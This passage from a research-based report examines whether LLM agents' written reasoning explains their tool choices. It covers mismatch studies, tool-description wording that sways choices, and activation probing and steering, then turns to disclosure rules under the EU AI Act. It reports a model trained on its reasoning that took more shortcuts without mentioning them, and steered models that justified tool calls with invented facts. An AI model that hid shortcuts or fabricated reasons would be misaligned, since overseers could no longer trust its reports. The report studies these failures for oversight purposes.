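They conclude that ReAct's gains come from the similarity between the examples and the task, and hardly at all from what the thoughts contain. The last column is good evidence that similarity matters, but the placebo results support the claim that the thoughts' content hardly matters only for the GPT models. Claude Opus won 34 of 60 games with the original thoughts, the most of the four models, but 18 with placebos.

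The experiment also changed only the examples, not the thoughts that the models wrote during each game. Many of those thoughts had little connection to a workable next step. GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an action that the game didn't allow, and GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 80%.

Yao and colleagues edited a model's thoughts in one failing run of the household game. A person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the agent then completed the task. This result is consistent with the arrow from thought to action, but it is a single case, and the hints gave the agent new information.

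### Thoughts that don't match the next action

It is easier to check whether an agent does what its thought says it will do. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, took 40 runs from each of three bug-fixing agents, 2,822 steps in all, and labelled by hand whether each action fitted the thought before it. These are the shares of steps that did not fit:

| Agent | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
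|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7% | 0% | 4.8% |

Mismatches were rare but more common in failed runs. In one case, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty one instead. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

Bouzenia and Pradel warn that even one mismatch can make a run fail, but their data show only a correlation. For RepairAgent, one in ten successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of 30 failed ones. Run length explains a good part of this gap, since failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22. If 1.4% of steps were mismatches regardless of the outcome, about 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain at least one.

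More than 96% of each agent's actions matched the preceding thought. This does not support the arrow, because a thought that merely accompanied a choice would match it just as well. If a model writes "I should run the tests" and then runs them, the step counts as aligned regardless of why the model chose to run them.

### Influences that the reasons may omit

Researchers can learn more by changing something that shouldn't affect the choice. Faghih and colleagues found that one added sentence made two models use a tool seven times as often. They also tried eight other kinds of edit on otherwise identical tools. When they added "This function is actively maintained" to one tool, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 79.7% of cases and the original in 18.6%. When the edit said that Google had developed the tool, the figures were 66.7% and 46.5% (they total more than 100% because a model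 could call both). Combining several edits made both GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen model use the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original.

Of the ten models tested, the most susceptible to wording in tool descriptions was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. When one tool's description included the sentence about being the most effective function, o4-mini used that tool correctly in 87.2% of cases and the tool with the original description in none. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but they haven't tested this.

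The study recorded only the models' calls, so it doesn't show whether their written reasons would have mentioned what influenced them. It does show how a plausible reason can fail to explain a choice. If the refund agent had two identical lookup tools and justified its choice by writing "this one can find the order", that would be true of both tools. The shop would have to swap the tools' descriptions to find out what had influenced the choice.

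Training can also make reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that this didn't mean the model took fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An engineer who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen a large but misleading improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

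If the shop's supplier had trained its model this way, a trace with no mention of skipping the policy check would be weak evidence that the check took place. The list of tool calls would still show whether it did. The shop can tell whether the agent followed the rules without trusting its reasons, but it can't learn why the agent broke a rule from reasons like these.

### A choice that researchers could read before the reasoning

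For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. If these numbers already contain the choice of step before the model writes a thought, the choice can't have begun in that thought. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this for the choice of whether to call a tool at all, using two small open models that reason before they answer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

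They gave the models requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each request came with a list of tools, and sometimes none of the tools was suitable. The researchers recorded the activations **x** just before the first word of reasoning and noted whether the model eventually called a tool. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier that computes

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−**w**·**x**)),

where **w** is a list of learned weights and *p* is the predicted probability of a tool call. Given one request that led to a tool call and one that didn't, the probe gave the higher score to the right one more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end in over 80% of cases.

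To find out whether these activations affect the choice, the researchers averaged them over the requests that led to a tool call (**μ**₊) and over those that didn't (**μ**₋). The difference, **v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, gives a direction from "no tool" to "tool". While the model ran, they replaced its activations **h** at one layer with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

A positive α pushes the model toward a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. They tested each push on 100 new requests where the model would normally have done the opposite. These are the shares that changed at the strongest setting:

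| Model | Benchmark | From no call to a call | From a call to no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, changed none.

The reasoning that came with the changed choices matters most for anyone reading traces. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model wrote that it had no way to play music, and declined. When the researchers altered its activations, it wrote that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool. Someone who read the trace would think the model had misunderstood the tool, and would not see that the altered activations had caused the call.

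This was typical. Two other language models compared the normal and altered responses. For Qwen on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the responses in which the push had produced a tool call. In 53 of these, the reasoning justified the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

### How far this opens the router box

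The experiment doesn't show that these models always decide before they reason. The researchers applied the push both before and throughout the reasoning, so it could have worked by changing the reasoning text. The push was also very strong. By their formula, α = 1 would be enough to move the average "no tool" state to the average "tool" state, and they used values from 4 to 30.

The accurate early predictions may also reflect how obvious many requests are. If a customer asks about the weather and the agent has a weather tool, anyone can guess the next step without looking inside the model. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict which tool a request needed, but a text-comparison program given only the request was right about as often.

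The researchers tried to separate the model's choice from the topic of the request by shuffling the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. For Gemma 3 4B, the prediction from the activations matched the answer under the current order 172 times and the answer under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, no better than chance, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma's result is clear evidence that the prediction reflected the choice rather than the topic.

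Changing the choice worked better. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a push from one tool toward another switched the call in 56–78% of tool pairs, depending on the model. Without the push, the models chose the target tool at most 1% of the time. At the last layer, the push mostly raised the score of the first part of the tool's name. But in the middle layers of the three models examined closely, it switched more calls than a push that only raised the name's score. Part of the choice therefore takes shape before the model begins to write the name.

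The refund shop can learn only a little from this about what happens inside the box labelled "model". It could in principle get a warning just before a tool call. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains probes for this purpose, one to predict whether the next step needs a tool and another to rate the next action's risk as low, medium or high. But the shop would need access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. A probe's score also doesn't show what in the customer's message produced it. Most of Wu, Wang and colleagues' results come from single requests, and they haven't tested their pushes inside a running agent loop.

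### Reasoning borrowed from another decision

There is also good evidence that the text of the reasoning can change the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions.

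The researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They then made the model choose immediately. It gave a probability of 60–67% to the move from the other decision and only 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for that prompt. This was true whether they borrowed the first 10% of the reasoning or the first 90%.

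A second test added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The sentence always changed the model's preference when the model was giving its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it still did so in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. Editing activations had much less effect. Pushing them toward a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push, and replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens worked in 20.8%.

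These results seem to contradict those of Esakkiraja and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could explain why. Okcu and colleagues edited a short stretch of reasoning instead of pushing the model throughout its reasoning, and they warn that other edits might work better. Choosing a move in the maze was also harder than deciding whether to call a tool. The model hadn't settled on a move before it began to reason, since the move it eventually made had an average probability of only 35% over the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

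In a typical decision, though, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated its choice explicitly, the preference was usually stable some 500 tokens before the statement. The rest of the reasoning may still have checked or strengthened the choice.

Both sets of results are consistent with a tendency inside the model shaping the reasoning, which then helps to produce the action. Qwen's results on When2Call offer some support, since the push toward a tool call worked in 62% of cases when the model reasoned first but in only 29% when it answered directly. This may be because the altered text carried part of the effect, or just because the push had more tokens to act on. If this explanation is right, the arrow from thought to action represents a real influence, but the thought can still be a poor account of where the choice came from.

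### Finding faults with unreliable reasons

An engineer can use an agent's written reason as a clue without accepting it as an explanation. The best evidence for this comes from David and colleagues, who compared what the model had written in different runs and found an ambiguous "and" in their access-control instruction. Clarifying it made the agent far more accurate.

Written reasons can also expose faults in runs that look successful. Yao and colleagues read a sample of trivia runs with correct answers and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 6% of them. They attributed 47% of the runs with wrong answers to reasoning errors, including failures to break out of a loop of repeated steps. Bouzenia and Pradel found a run in which RepairAgent wrote at step 5 that all the tests had passed and at step 6 that the bug was still there. An engineer can use this contradiction to see which step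 to examine, whether or not either sentence affected what the agent did.

An agent's written reasons deserve more trust when it admits a fault in them than when it doesn't mention one. If the refund agent writes that it will skip the policy check to save time, the shop has good reason to investigate. Google's result shows why the shop shouldn't be reassured when such sentences stop appearing, especially if someone has trained the model on what it writes.

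The shop can test the sentence about the Gold member directly. In a copy of its systems, it could restore the run to the point just before that thought, then continue it 50 times with the original profile and 50 times with the customer changed to a regular member. If the agent skips the check in about 40 runs either way, membership isn't the reason, and rewriting the instruction about Gold members wouldn't help. If the number falls from 40 to 5 with the regular profile, membership matters. The shop can then test whether the written thought matters too by keeping the Gold profile and deleting only the sentence.

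## What developers publish and what regulators require

The refund shop can restore one of its agent's runs, change a detail and see what happens. Its customers can't do this, nor can a researcher or journalist who wants to check the shop's claims, because they usually don't have the code or the traces. They usually have a product page, some user documentation and perhaps a diagram.

### Thirty agents in the AI Agent Index

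Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates, then narrowed the list using their own criteria. An agent had to choose its tools, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the chat and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming and suitable for general tasks. The agent or its developer had to be prominent, for example because the developer was valued at $1 billion or more.

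The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, covering the company, technical design, user control, conduct on the web and safety. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps are in the eight safety fields for each agent, where 135 of 240 are empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110. Developers were more open about models, tools and memory, though 23 of the 30 products are entirely closed source.

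| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Open-source framework or harness | 7 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

Users see these traces for their own runs, so the traces don't show an outsider what the agent does for anyone else.

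An empty field means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, though the developer may still have run the tests. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, so the Index can't show whether a published description is accurate. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

### What the Claude Code entry leaves out

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent can use files, shell commands and outside tools. It asks permission before it edits files, runs shell commands or reads outside its starting folder. It can write only to that folder and its subfolders, and a sandbox is available. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning and a to-do list, and can stop the agent at any time.

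Most of this describes the agent's parts and limits, and anyone with a subscription can test some of it, for example by asking Claude Code to write a file somewhere else. The entry doesn't include the system prompt, a typical sequence of steps, or how often the agent runs tests before it finishes. It also doesn't mention hooks or subagents, and Liu and colleagues needed extracted source code to describe how those work.

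The safety evidence is also less specific to the agent than it appears. Staufer and colleagues list Claude Code among four products with a system card (a developer's report on its tests) for the agent itself. But the card cited in that entry is for a model, Opus 4.5, though it has a section on agentic misuse. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two agents with a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A model's card is not enough to describe an agent because the same model can behave differently in another harness. At least four versions of Opus have come out since the Opus 4.5 card.

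### A hiring agent under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest documentation rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment agents. The refund agent would normally not be high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats customer-service agents as high-risk only if they feed into decisions such as those on credit or insurance.

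Suppose the shop uses the same kind of loop and a rented general-purpose model to build a second agent, which reads job applications, checks qualifications, ranks candidates and emails them. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a company doing this becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The shop would therefore have to document the hiring agent, and the model's supplier would have to help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

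The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the shop to write this documentation before the agent goes into service and keep it up to date. The documentation is for public authorities and notified bodies (independent organizations that assess products). Article 11 doesn't require the shop to show it to anyone else, including job applicants.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to include the system's "general logic", its main design choices, what it is designed to optimize for, and an architecture description explaining how components "build on or feed into each other". An annotated diagram of the agent's loop would cover much of the architecture description. Developers must also give version details, signed test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes and a description of relevant changes. *Annex IV* does not explicitly require them to document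 the typical routes an agent takes or measure how much those routes vary.

Logs are more likely to contain information about routes. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. But the article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so it leaves unclear whether a hiring agent must log every tool call. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of tool calls, model versions and errors aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in human oversight.

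### A new model behind the same diagram

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets this test:

not planned in the initial assessment **and** (compliance affected **or** intended purpose changed)

In the initial assessment, the provider demonstrates that the system meets the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight and logging. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. According to Schnurr, EU product guidance lets providers skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. This will save an agent's provider little work if a new model could alter every route the agent takes.

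Suppose the supplier replaces the hiring agent's model, and the new one often ranks candidates before checking their qualifications. The architecture description is still correct. The shop has to record the new model version, and the logs should help reveal that the order of steps has changed. The replacement is probably a substantial modification if the shop hadn't planned for it and the rankings become less accurate, but probably not if the initial assessment covered model updates and set limits that the new model stays within.

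The same test applies to a new prompt. Schnurr counts a revised system prompt that unlocks new capabilities as one of the changes that may alter a system's risks.

A new tool description can greatly change an agent's routes, as Faghih and colleagues found, without having any legal significance. If an added sentence made the hiring agent favor one of two identical tools for reading applications, the agent's compliance would not change. A change can also matter legally without affecting routes. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company lowers the cut-off for its shortlist through a settings page. The tool may then carry different risks, although its code and training data are the same.

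An update to one system can change how another behaves. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. If an update improves the first program but shifts its scores, the second may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

Providers can cover more later changes by making the initial assessment broader. But Annex IV requires them to describe in detail the planned changes and how the system will stay compliant, so writing "we may change the model" is unlikely to be enough.

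### Drift during use

An agent's behavior can change without anyone installing anything. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the agent chooses from a documented list of tools, and the provider foresaw and tested this, the variation is part of the approved system. If the agent keeps training on its users' data and the provider hadn't assessed this, the result may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that builds up memory across sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools.

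Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should treat the agent's state at run time as "versioned architecture". The hiring shop would save dated copies of the tool list, memory and policy rules, and compare the agent's behavior with that in the original assessment. Otherwise it couldn't tell ordinary variation from a real change in behavior. They conclude that companies can't lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if the agents' drift can't be traced, and they call this the current legal position.

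The timing, at least, is now out of date, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, sets later dates for the high-risk requirements. The requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The amendment also exempts most high-risk systems released before the relevant date unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", a phrase Article 3 doesn't define. Suppose the shop launches its hiring agent in early 2027 and replaces the model in 2028. If the trained routing policy is the real design, the shop has replaced most of it. But the shop would have a strong incentive to argue that the design is what the architecture diagram shows, in which case nothing significant has changed.

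### Guidance for agents

According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Schnurr asked in June for guidance on general-purpose agents that end up doing high-risk work. For example, an office assistant might start comparing job candidates as part of a larger task. There may be no initial assessment to compare its later behavior with.

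Singapore's government announced guidance for agents in January 2026 in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has since updated it. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

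The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds controls and logging to its diagram of an agent's core components. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. It advises organizations to test before release whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools properly. Because organizations can't foresee every risk, it advises them to introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it. IMDA also recommends a process for managing changes, since small changes can have outsized effects.

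It is doubtful that detailed operating instructions limit the decisions an agent can make at each stage, as IMDA assumes. The agents in the AgentLTL and MANTRA tests had detailed procedures and often didn't follow them.

### Reasons for secrecy and for access

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A system prompt or harness may have taken months to develop, and a competitor could copy it in minutes. Traces can contain customers' personal data. Descriptions also go out of date quickly, and Schnurr warns that if too many updates count as substantial, companies may avoid improving their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.)

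Security justifies withholding some details more than others. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a list of safety gaps could help attackers, and they include only information that was already public. A trace showing which phrases cause the refund agent to skip its policy check would help dishonest customers. Publishing the rule in the refund gate wouldn't help them much, because a correctly written gate blocks the refund even if they know how it works.

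Auditors want data from runs because tests of the model alone can miss what the agent does. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on the model, so the model's documentation alone may falsely reassure a buyer. The developer's own records may also be hard to verify. ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the Index that cryptographically signs its web requests, which lets sites confirm where the requests came from. It is much harder to prove what the other 29 products did.

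Confidential access can meet some of these needs, but it doesn't help an outsider who has only the diagram. Nannini and colleagues note that authorities can already request documentation and source code under the Act. The amendment also lets the AI Office order companies to explain the systems it supervises and give access to them.

### Disclosures that make a diagram testable

The refund shop could publish enough for outsiders to test its diagram without releasing customers' traces. The information it needs to disclose depends on the claims in the diagram.

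| Claim | What the shop would disclose | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has these tools | A dated list with the full descriptions | Compare it with traces from a test account |
| No refund comes before an approval | The rule, the code that enforces it and every other way to issue a refund | Read the code and try to get around it in a test copy |
| Most runs follow this path | The share that do, for each kind of request, with the number of runs, model, prompt and settings | Repeat the runs with new requests |
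| The description is current | A dated record of changes to the model, prompts, tools and permissions | Repeat the tests after each change |

A published percentage is much easier to disprove than an arrow in a diagram. Suppose the shop states that 95% of ordinary refund requests follow the drawn path. An outsider sends 100 independent requests of that kind to the test copy, and 12 runs leave the path. If the shop's figure were right, 12 or more runs would leave the path in fewer than one in 200 such tests, so the outsider would have good evidence that the figure was wrong for those requests.

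The outsider should choose the requests, because the shop could tune its agent to a fixed list. The test copy also has to match the live system. Without those disclosures, an outsider can still recover part of the graph through the chat window, as Lin and colleagues did, but can't tell whether a difference from the diagram comes from a drawing mistake or a recent prompt change.
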